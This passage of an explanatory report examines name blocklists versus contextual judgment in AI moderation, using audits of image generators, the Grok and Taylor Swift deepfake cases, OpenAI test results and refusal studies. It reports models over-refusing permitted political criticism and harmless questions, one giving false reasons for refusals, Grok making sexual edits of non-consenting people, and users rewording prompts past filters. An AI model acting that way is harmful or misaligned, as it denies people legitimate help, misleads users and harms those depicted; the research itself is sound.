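A model's false claim about someone justifies blocking their name only while the model keeps repeating it. Hood says the newer version of ChatGPT had his story right, yet his name still stopped the app from answering in December 2024, about twenty months after his complaint. A user who asked ChatGPT who exposed the bribery couldn't get his name, even though an Australian court had commended his courage as a whistleblower. OpenAI could have tested the model every few months with the filter off and unblocked the names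 that no longer produced false claims.

OpenAI could also have asked the people whose names it blocked. Turley says the company never contacted him, and Zittrain never requested a block. Turley suggests that people may need a "right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, though he concedes that American law has no precedent for one. Some people would rather risk an occasional false answer than be left out of a product that hundreds of millions use, while others would prefer to be left out, as Scorza apparently did.

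Neither step would help the namesakes, because OpenAI has no way of finding them. To help them, the filter would have to depend on the task. A model is most likely to repeat a false story about someone when it answers a question about them from memory, and least likely when it sorts a class list or corrects the spelling in a cover letter. A filter that applied only to questions answered from memory would have protected Hood just as well and let nearly every David Mayer use ChatGPT normally.

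## Harmful requests that filters and models let through

A name filter can interrupt thousands of harmless conversations and still miss the requests it is meant to stop. People complain less about missed requests than about wrongful refusals, because the user got what they wanted and the person the output concerns may never see it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from deliberate tests and two large scandals.

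### Naming a celebrity and describing one

The audit that Hoag and colleagues ran at Sony AI in March 2026 shows how much can depend on whether a prompt includes a name. They sent their 1,809 prompts to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to the eleven commercial ones. For each of the 201 subjects, three prompts named the subject and six only described the subject's appearance, either in sentences or as strings of keywords. Forty-six of the subjects were celebrities, such as Julia Roberts and Elon Musk, and the rest were logos and fictional characters.

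The open-weight models refused no prompts. Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 each refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that gave a name. Most of the named prompts they accepted asked for logos, so they refused nearly every prompt that named a person or character. Adding a description after the name did not lower the refusal rate. On average, the fourteen models refused only 7 to 8 per cent of the prompts that gave no name.

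Those averages include cartoon characters and logos. The figures for celebrities alone are lower, and the ranges below cover the three ways the prompts described them.

| Model | Prompts describing a celebrity: refused | Prompts describing a celebrity: recognisable subject produced |
|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 0–2% | 2–4% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 1–4% | 2–7% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 18–39% | 4–5% |
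| Average of all 14 models | 4–6% | 7–8% |

Gen-4 Image and Nova Canvas refused nearly all requests that named a celebrity, but hardly any that described the celebrity instead. A list of blocked names would produce that pattern, though the researchers couldn't see which checks the companies ran. Titan Image G2 still refused many of the descriptions, so Amazon may also have used a classifier on the prompt or the finished picture.

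The models rarely produced a recognisable celebrity from a description, but this is weak evidence that their safeguards work. A small language model wrote the descriptions, and some were vague. In one, it described the actor Daniel Craig as a tall, lean man with short dark hair, piercing blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits many men. Superheroes are easier to describe because of their costumes, and the models produced a recognisable subject from nearly half of the longer descriptions and keyword lists for them. Hoag and colleagues point out that developers may also have removed celebrities from the models' training data.

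The figures for recognisable subjects come from another AI model that checked each picture for a real celebrity, a character or a logo. When the researchers compared its results with human labels, it was right only 67.7 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Its published scores imply that it gave false alarms on nearly half of the check images that lacked the subject. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on the described celebrities, since it reported a recognisable subject for fewer than one prompt in ten, but the right-hand column is still only a rough guide. The refusal figures are more reliable because the researchers counted refusals from error codes. The main exception is Google's Nano Banana, which returned only an "unknown" error that they treated as a refusal.

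The audit also provides little evidence about harm. Its plainest prompt was a request for "a depiction of" the celebrity, and an ordinary portrait of Daniel Craig hurts nobody. Refusing that request would be overblocking under the policy behind the eight Whitlock requests. The strict models therefore refused many harmless requests that included a name, and two of them would have had few other safeguards against a harmful request that left the name out.

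### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, sexual AI images of Taylor Swift spread across X. One apparently drew 47 million views before X removed the account that posted it, according to B&T's *X Blocks Searches For Taylor Swift After Site Flooded With X-Rated Deepfakes*. By then the images had reached other platforms. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer, Microsoft's free image generator.

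Swift should be an easy case for a name list, since she is world-famous and few people share her name. Designer refused her name as normally written, but BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, says reporters could still get pictures of her by wording the request slightly differently. They couldn't reproduce the exact images from X.

Microsoft responded in part by strengthening its filtering of prompt text, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The company also said that its code of conduct already banned "adult or non-consensual intimate content" and that people who kept trying to create it could lose access. Better text matching would have closed the gap users had found, but it would not have protected women whose names Microsoft had not listed. The code of conduct applied regardless of whom an image showed, so checking finished images for sexual content would have enforced it for everyone. If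 Designer did make the images, any such check it had must have missed them.

X blocked searches for Taylor Swift's name. PBS NewsHour's *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024) found that users could still find posts about her by slightly changing how they typed the search. The block must also have hidden ordinary posts about her music from fans who searched in the usual way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) called the block a likely stopgap.

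The block was defensible as a stopgap because the share of harmful searches and the damage each one did were both unusually high that week. X was still removing copies of the images, and each hour of delay let more people see them. Once X had removed most of them, the block would have mainly stopped searches by fans.

### Grok and photographs of strangers

On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo on X of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress her down to a bikini. She told Vicens and Satter, for *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*, that she didn't think much of the requests at first, but Grok altered the picture.

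Her photograph was one of many. In late December xAI, the company that develops Grok, had released a feature that let users edit pictures of real people by typing short instructions. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million, or 41 per cent, were sexualised images of women. According to The Nightly's *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand.

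The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit group, gave a higher estimate. It judged about 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group extrapolated from this sample to the 4.6 million images Grok made over eleven days, which gave about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a sampling error of roughly a fifth either way.

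In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December and found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of them. The three percentages differ partly because the researchers used different categories and dates. All three show sexualised pictures on a very large scale, but none establishes how many were of real people who hadn't agreed, because software can't determine that from an image.

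On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users, as The Independent reported. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but Grok would still make the same kinds. X added technical restrictions on 14 January, but Engadget noted that the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing people in pictures.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested the new limits on themselves. Between 14 and 16 January they gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it the picture would be used to degrade the person. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok also complied when they said the subject had not consented, although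 its public account on X was no longer producing as many such images.

Governments reacted quickly. On 6 January, Chan (2026) described an international backlash in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, and several countries banned Grok, according to Space Daily. The European Commission announced an investigation into X on 26 January. Britain's data protection authority and its communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened investigations. The British case has moved slowly, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after the images appeared.

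### When the request contains no name

A name list could have done almost nothing to protect Yukari. Suppose someone copies a photograph of Dana Whitlock, the nurse, from her hospital's website and asks an image generator to "put her in a bikini". The instruction contains no name to check against a list, and neither does the photograph unless her badge is legible. Named-entity filters and entity linking would fail for the same reason.

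Face matching would have helped only if she had already joined an opt-out list and supplied a reference picture, but she had no reason to think that anyone would do this to her. Meta's Muse Image tied its pictures to an Instagram account whose owner could change a setting, whereas an uploaded file has no such link. To protect everyone this way, a company would need a database of the whole population's faces, which would itself seriously invade privacy.

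The system doesn't need to identify the woman in the photograph, because a sexual edit made without her consent would be just as wrong if she were a senator. It needs to recognise that the photograph shows a real person and that the result would be sexual. A model that examines the photograph and the instruction together can recognise both, even when the person is a stranger. If it has no reliable evidence that she agreed, it should refuse.

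Some harmless users would lose out. A woman might want to see how a swimsuit would look on her before buying it, and she can't prove in a prompt that the photograph is of her. A company could make an exception for people who have recorded their own face in the app, as users of Sora 2's cameos did.

### Error rates in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives figures for a system that relies mainly on models to apply its policies. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to produce images that violate those policies, which cover subjects such as sex and violence. In standard mode the generator made 685 violating images, according to an AI grader that judged each one ten times. The checks on prompts and images caught all but 27 of them.

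Those 27 misses are 3.9 per cent of the violating images but only 0.9 per cent of all attempts. The two measures differ even more for the "thinking" mode, in which OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly, for a total of 6,944 attempts. The generator made 464 violating images and the checks missed 58 of them, or 12.5 per cent, a much higher share than in standard mode. But the generator made violating images less often, so one got through in only 0.8 per cent of attempts, slightly below the standard-mode rate.

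In September, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, again using prompts designed to break the rules.

| Share of test prompts that led to a violating image being shown | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Flare | Images 2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% |
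| "Other", including compromising pictures of real people | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% |

The newer versions did better overall, but the counts behind some rows are tiny. The sexual percentages would fit a set of 193 prompts in which the three systems let through four images, two and one. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of violating images shown, either overall or in any category. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64 per cent, up from 0.9 in April, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. No row isolates sexual pictures of real people, so the cards don't show how often OpenAI's system would fail someone like Yukari.

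OpenAI warns in both cards that these rates don't describe ordinary use. Applying the 1.09 per cent rate to all 4 billion images a week would give about 44 million violating images, a gross overestimate because most users aren't trying to break the rules. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, about 4,400 violating images would get through each week at the same failure rate. Outsiders can't estimate the real total unless OpenAI publishes the actual share of such requests.

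A low success rate per attempt is also less reassuring when a user is persistent. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a violating image, a user who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Microsoft's threat to cut off people who keep trying addresses this problem, which checking each request separately cannot solve.

### Whether judgment does any better

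Defenders of name lists can reply that Grok had enough context to refuse. Reporters told it that the subject was vulnerable, or that they meant to degrade the person, and it often made the picture anyway. A string match would at least have refused every request that contained a listed name, regardless of the rest of the conversation.

The reply is a fair criticism of Grok, but it does little to support name lists. The requests involved uploaded photographs of reporters, whose names a company was unlikely to have listed in advance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, according to Particle News' *Reuters Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Sexualized Images Despite Claimed Limits*. This suggests that models at the time could refuse such requests, and that the fault lay in what xAI allowed Grok to do.

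The Grok case shows that contextual judgment works only as well as the policy behind it. A model that weighs the user's reasons can misjudge them or believe a false one. When a single mistake causes grave harm and almost no reason would justify the request, it is better for the developer to stop the model from weighing reasons at all.

Unlike a name list, such a fixed rule applies to what the output contains, whoever the person is. A model still has to recognise when the rule applies, for instance by deciding whether an image is sexual, and it will sometimes be wrong. But no explanation from the user can create an exception.

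### Harms that justify a fixed rule

The inequality used earlier for names also applies to kinds of request, and it most clearly supports a fixed rule against sexual images of children, because a child can't consent, famous or not. In November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects such images, with advice on integrating it into a child safety system. The hard part is judging age. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (AI Forensics, 2026) used Google's Gemini to estimate which people looked 18 or younger, and any such estimate will be unreliable near the boundary. A system should therefore refuse a sexual image of anyone who might be a child, even though it will wrongly refuse some images of young-looking adults.

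The case for a rule against realistic sexual images of real adults is nearly as strong, unless the company itself has recorded the person's consent. Legislators and regulators increasingly treat these images as a separate category, as the Take It Down Act does in the United States. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The rule should be narrower than a ban on all bare skin, which would block holiday photographs and medical illustrations. It also shouldn't extend automatically to text, because it would then cover parodies like the one of Jerry Falwell.

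A narrower rule would suit home addresses. A system that can search the web should never look up a private person's address for a stranger, but the rule shouldn't cover addresses the user supplies, such as the nurse's own on her cover letter.

The fake arrest photograph is a weaker candidate for a fixed rule, because film-makers and teachers have honest uses for such pictures. A fixed rule can cover users who admit they plan to pass the picture off as real, as in requests 5 and 8. Without that admission, a model has to judge case by case.

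## Whether similar requests get the same answer

Tests of image generators in 2024 and of language models in 2026 only partly support the claim that name lists are more consistent than case-by-case judgment. Supporters of name lists argue that a string match always treats the same text the same way, while a model that judges each request may give different answers to two people who ask for the same thing.

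The easiest check is to send one request many times. If a system refuses it with probability *r* on each attempt, two users who send it get the same answer with probability

*r*² + (1 − *r*)²

A string match either always or never refuses a given text, so two users who send the same text always get the same answer. A model that refuses the text four times in five gives two users the same answer 68 per cent of the time. This rate doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. It is 100 per cent for a system with no checks, and also for a filter that refuses every request about Senator Whitlock, even though that filter wrongly refuses to summarise her voting record.

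People who complain of unequal treatment are often also comparing requests that differ. They may have reworded the request, asked about a different politician or used a different app, and a string match can also give different answers in all of those cases.

### Three image services during the 2024 election

Greene and colleagues recorded OpenAI's prompt rewriting as part of a wider comparison of three image services. They based 400 prompts about eight politicians on 200 headlines from 31 news sites, some reputable and some not. GPT-4o wrote two prompts from each headline, a request for a photograph and a paraphrase of that request. Every week for 18 weeks, the researchers sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and the art-focused service StarryAI. The results only describe 2024, because OpenAI has since replaced its image model several times.

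OpenAI blocked 17 per cent of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI blocked 15 per cent and StarryAI blocked none. Nobody labelled which prompts deserved a refusal, so these rates can't show which service was right.

OpenAI and Stability AI have similar totals, but their weekly rates followed different patterns. OpenAI's generally stayed between 15 and 20 per cent. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its rate jumped to about 64 per cent, 85 times the previous week's rate. It stayed high until two weeks after the election. Four weeks at that level would account for nearly all of the company's 1,063 blocks, so its 15 per cent average doesn't match the rate in any single week.

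During the jump, Stability AI blocked 96 per cent of the prompts about the four people on the presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent of those about the other four politicians. Some prompts in the second group also named a candidate, such as one for an image of Kamala Harris with a possible running mate, and this may account for part of the 31.5 per cent.

The researchers saw no clear change in the company's policy to explain the jump. A block that starts shortly before a vote and ends shortly after it is easy to defend, since forged pictures of candidates do the most damage in those weeks. But a user who made a picture of Harris in mid-October would have found the same request blocked two weeks later, with only a standard message about content moderation. A reviewer would have called the service permissive in mid-October and strict a week later.

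A new name list or a classifier with a lower threshold could have caused the jump. The researchers saw only the services' responses, so they couldn't determine the cause. Stability AI blocked the same two prompts in all 18 weeks. One mentioned posts about "drugs and sex" and the other mentioned sexual harassment, so the subject probably triggered those blocks rather than the politicians' names.

### Rewording the same prompt

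When Stability AI blocked one of two paraphrased versions of a prompt, it also blocked the other 96 per cent of the time. OpenAI did so 25 per cent of the time.

Both figures should be compared with chance. OpenAI blocked 17 per cent of all prompts, so if it had blocked prompts at random, it would have blocked the paraphrase of a blocked prompt about 17 per cent of the time. Its actual rate was only a little higher.

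Stability AI had an easier test, because nearly all of its blocks fell in weeks when it was blocking most prompts anyway. Suppose that in those weeks it looked only at whether the politician was on a presidential ticket, and otherwise blocked by lot at the rates above. The two versions would then have agreed in

(0.96² + 0.315²) ÷ (0.96 + 0.315) ≈ 80 per cent

of the cases in which it blocked one of them. Its actual 96 per cent is still clearly higher, but the contrast with OpenAI is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

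OpenAI's answers also changed over time. The only prompt it blocked in every one of the 18 weeks was a request for a photograph of Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. It blocked a similar number of prompts each week, but often not the same ones. Greene and colleagues think prompt rewriting probably explains the low agreement between paraphrases. If the rewritten wording varied between attempts, any later check would have run on different text each time.

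OpenAI looks much more consistent when judged by whether a user could get a picture of a named politician. Rewriting left a politician's name in only 1 per cent of prompts, so a user who asked for Tim Walz got either an error message or a picture of an unnamed politician, and which one was largely a matter of luck. The researchers counted names in the prompts but didn't check the faces in the pictures, so a few may still have shown the politician requested. Even so, OpenAI kept candidates' names from reaching its generator throughout the campaign, while Stability AI did so for about a month.

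When one of the two services blocked a prompt, the other also blocked it about 10 per cent of the time, which is no more than chance would produce. A user refused by one could therefore usually get the picture from the other. StarryAI accepted every prompt.

The paraphrases were all meant to keep the politician in the prompt. Removing the name is a harder test of consistency, and checks that depend on names do badly on it. In Sony AI's audit, two commercial models refused nearly every request that named a celebrity but hardly any that described the same person without naming them.

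### Political criticism in ten places

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests the models' own decisions more directly. The Board is a panel of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. One of the ten models tested was Meta's, but the company had no part in the research. The Board accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional safety filters there, so the refusals it counted came from the models themselves.

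In March 2026 the Board sent each model seven kinds of request about ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising people in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. For each place the requests covered a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the ruling party, and the government in general. The Board repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

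Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 14 per cent of these requests for the five permissive places and 34 per cent for the five restrictive ones. The Oversight Board also counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, which seems right, since the user had asked for criticism.

The Board also calculated the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests). The plain averages differ by a factor of about three. In a statistical model that accounts for some AI systems refusing far more than others, the factor is 8.6, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 27. The range is wide, no doubt because the comparison uses only ten places.

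The models were more cautious about restrictive countries than permissive ones only when someone asked for help with criticism. They declined to give opinions on leaders and governments 41 per cent of the time for both groups. They refused requests to justify or joke about violence 94 per cent of the time for permissive countries and 92 per cent for restrictive ones.

It didn't appear in every model, either.

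| Model | Critical flyers and limericks refused: permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Three of these models treated the two groups alike, so letting a model decide doesn't always lead to unequal treatment. But all three had other problems. GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of requests to criticise people in either group, which is overblocking under any policy that allows criticism of officials. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for criticism, but they also fulfilled more than a quarter of the requests about violence.

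The Oversight Board didn't analyse requests about named people separately from those about offices, institutions and governments, so the 34 per cent figure doesn't measure how much difference a name makes. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, refused to criticise "the King of Thailand" when the prompt gave only the title.

### The same flyer about different leaders

The Oversight Board reports how three models responded when a request for a protest flyer named a leader. The model the study calls "Claude Sonnet 4" is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

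| Flyers refused out of five requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
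| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Norodom Sihamoni (Cambodia) | not reported | 5 | 5 |

Five attempts each are too few to draw a conclusion from the difference between Boric and Ishiba, but the difference between Trump and Xi is unlikely to be due to chance. If Claude had refused half of all such requests at random, it would have refused none of the Trump requests and all five of the Xi requests in only about one in a thousand repetitions of the test.

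Claude often explained its refusals with a rule it didn't follow. Once, when it declined to criticise Erdogan, it added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers about Trump, all five about King Charles and one about Erdogan. Gemini 3 Pro gave a similar reason for refusing a flyer about Xi, after writing every flyer the Board requested about six other leaders.

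The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so there may be no such rule in Anthropic's or Google's instructions. A false explanation still does harm, because a user who hears that Claude makes no flyers about any politician has no reason to try the same request with Trump's name, and so won't discover the unequal treatment or complain about it.

Llama's results are the most awkward for people who favour contextual judgment. Llama refused every flyer about three leaders, often with just "I can't help with that," and wrote nearly every flyer about the other seven. A blocklist of three names would have produced almost the same results. The cloud filters were off, so the most likely cause is something Llama learned in training. A model can evidently learn to treat certain names much as a blocklist would, but because there is no actual list, nobody can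 read the entries, see who added them or delete them.

Claude's treatment of Erdogan has a different drawback, which is that the refusals mainly stop people who accept the first answer. If one attempt in five succeeds, a user who tries five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one flyer. For a harmless request, that is a nuisance and a little unfair. If a model were equally erratic about a forbidden request, the users most determined to do harm would be the most likely to get through.

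### Risk to the person asking

Treating these leaders differently is defensible because requests that differ by only a few words can put users at different levels of risk. Someone who hands out a flyer attacking the king in Bangkok may be prosecuted, while someone who does the same in London almost certainly won't be.

The test's wording strengthens this defence. The flyer prompt began with "There is a protest in" and the name of the place, which gave good reason to think that somebody would use the flyer there. The Oversight Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The test requests came from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention that. The study therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to a user who said the protest was in Brisbane.

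Two other results fit the same explanation. The models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a limerick is less likely to lead to an arrest at a demonstration. The Board also asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Their reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of the 232 "no" answers for restrictive places and 12 per cent of the 145 for permissive places. A model's written reasoning isn't dependable evidence of why it answered as it did, but a difference that large is at least suggestive.

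Taiwan doesn't fit this pattern, because it protects free speech strongly yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places and the highest of the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of the five flyers about President Lai. Turkey doesn't fit well either, because it enforces laws against criticising those in power, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdogan. The models may have been reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, and only indirectly to the danger for the user. That would explain Taiwan's high refusal rate.

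Risk to the user is also a better reason for a warning than for a refusal. A dissident in Bangkok probably understands the danger better than the model does, and a Thai exile in London faces much less of it. The model could warn that the flyer may be illegal in Thailand and then write it. Users would then get the same help whichever leader they asked about, and only the advice would differ. A developer who wants a model to consider the user's safety can put that in the written policy, where readers can object to it.

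Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all of its reasoning about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Several AI companies tell users not to break local laws, so their models may have learned to treat such a flyer as forbidden. Social media companies can handle these laws more narrowly by hiding a post only in the country that bans it. A chatbot with access to its users' locations could do the same. A model that refuses everyone applies Thai law to people outside Thailand's jurisdiction. The Oversight Board regards these laws as violations of international human rights law, and it wants companies to tell users when a law has affected an answer and which law.

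The pattern could also have come from the training data without anyone intending it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May, in which researchers asked chatbots the same questions in different languages. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'." The researchers traced such differences to text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to steer the chatbots.

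The Oversight Board used only English, so switching languages can't explain its results. But English text about Thailand includes many reports of people prosecuted for insulting the king, and a model could learn from those reports that the subject is dangerous. The Board suspects that training data accounts for some of the weaker differences and that later training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, accounts for the more consistent ones. It could not test this from the outside.

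These findings all concern models available in March 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The Board cautions that its results may not hold for updated versions. The figures in both tables are best read as evidence that this kind of failure occurs, since current models could refuse more or less often.

### One model, two ways to reach it

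A study of a different kind of request shows that a newer model can still be inconsistent. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single anonymous text and asked who wrote it. Without searching the web, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for about 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. For people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, it was right 69 per cent of the time.

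Suppose Dana Whitlock, the nurse, complains anonymously on Reddit about staffing at her hospital, and a manager pastes her comment into a chatbot and asks who wrote it. A filter can't catch a name in the request, because a name appears only in the answer. That answer could get her fired, or a colleague if it is wrong. A privacy policy that protects her home address should also protect her here.

Claude Fable 5.2 refused far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, than through the API. When the researchers sent it the same 1,258 Reddit comments both ways, it gave no answer for 323 (26 per cent) through Claude Code and 14 (about 1 per cent) through the API.

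Desai and colleagues then ran a more careful comparison with 500 Reddit comments and 500 peer reviews of scientific papers. They asked the model about each text twice, once with a single-line question about who wrote it and once with long instructions to give evidence and a best answer even if unsure.

| Written refusals out of 500 texts | Through Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, one-line question | 443 | 77 |
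| Reddit comments, long instructions | 199 | 16 |
| Peer reviews, one-line question | 205 | 22 |
| Peer reviews, long instructions | 268 | 14 |

These counts exclude replies stating that the model couldn't identify the author. The samples included extra texts by people familiar to the model, so the rates don't describe typical requests. The comparison between the two routes is still fair because both received the same texts.

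The study doesn't establish why the model wrote so many more refusals on one route than on the other. The researchers had ruled out the most obvious explanations by replacing Claude Code's standing instructions with their own, switching off its tools and removing the account holder's email address. An extra filter in Claude Code doesn't explain the difference either, because the model itself wrote the refusals, and automatic blocks and other failures never exceeded 16 out of 500 on either route.

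Wording mattered as well, though less predictably. In Claude Code, the long instructions cut refusals for Reddit comments by more than half but raised them for peer reviews. Refusals rose for peer reviews partly because the model often answered the one-line question by saying it couldn't tell who the author was, which didn't count as a refusal.

Claude usually explained its refusals by saying that it might name the wrong person. It gave this reason in 422 of the 443 refusals in the first row and mentioned privacy in only 6. With the long instructions, moving from the API to Claude Code cut the number of wrong names on Reddit comments from 299 to 146, but right names fell only from 181 to 145. Those refusals prevented many false accusations but did little to protect anonymous writers. With the one-line question, right names fell much further, from 157 to 22.

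Repeating the same test also changed individual answers. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the Reddit comments five times through the API. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9 and 31.1 per cent, but it gave the same answer all five times for only a third of the comments. Most of the changes were from one wrong name to another, so they didn't affect the score, but each would have pointed the hospital manager to a different innocent person. The total for OpenAI's blocking in 2024 also stayed steady while individual decisions changed.

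Name filters can also give different results on the two routes. ChatGPT's filter blocked Jonathan Zittrain's name in the app but not in the API. The string match was perfectly consistent, but only where OpenAI had installed it. A model's judgment is present wherever the model is used, so some refusals occurred on both routes in the authorship tests, though in one comparison one route had nineteen times as many as the other.

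## How contextual judgment could be trained

Models can pick up unintended habits about named people during training, as Llama apparently did with the three leaders it wouldn't criticise. A developer that wants better habits has to train for them, and the published methods follow broadly the same steps. The developer writes a rule, builds examples of requests and good answers, and has people or another model grade new answers against the rule. The model is then adjusted to produce more answers like those that got high grades. Most of the experiments dealt with crime, private data or political persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model could learn to handle satire of a real senator.

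### Writing the rule

A rule for requests about politicians might read:

> Write satire, however unkind, about how office-holders do their jobs if a reasonable person wouldn't take it as fact, because voters need to be able to ridicule the people who govern them. Don't make a realistic picture of an invented crime for someone who plans to present it as real, because viewers will believe a false accusation. This applies whether or not the request names the person. If the user wants a realistic arrest scene for a drama, offer one with an invented politician.

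The reasons help with requests that the rule doesn't mention. If a user asks for a fake recording of Senator Whitlock confessing to bribery and plans to present it as real, the reason for refusing the photograph applies equally. The last sentence settles a hard case that the model might otherwise decide differently each time.

OpenAI's Model Spec similarly uses a small number of borderline examples, usually showing both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer. OpenAI argues that smarter models will still need such guidance, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make when people's values conflict.

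### Teaching the model the text

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model a written policy. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant policy into the prompt, had the model reason about the policy before answering, and used a second model to filter out poor results. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the policy and reason from it. In a final stage, a grading model with access to the policy scored new answers, and the reasoning model learned from the scores.

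A training example for the limerick would contain the user's request, a few lines of reasoning (the woman holds public office, the limerick is about her public speeches, and it contains nothing a reader would take as fact) and the limerick itself. People don't have to write these answers, so a developer can produce new examples soon after changing the policy. OpenAI found that its o1 reasoning model was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that look harmful. It didn't report a test on requests about real people.

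Training a model to reason about a policy doesn't always prevent crude refusals. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained with STAR-1, a method that has the model reason over safety policies. The model refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured the same problem with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. STAR-1 raised the share of these questions that a small model refused from 1.6 to 36.4 per cent, and another method, SafePath, raised it to 41.2 per cent. A model could easily refuse a harmless request because it contains a politician's name.

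### Grading the answers

Grades from people can also make a model too cautious. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a first attempt at OpenAI to train a model on such grades. The model got a perfect safety score but refused every allowed request in the test set. The human graders had ranked too few refusals of harmless requests as bad answers, so the model never learned that such refusals were mistakes.

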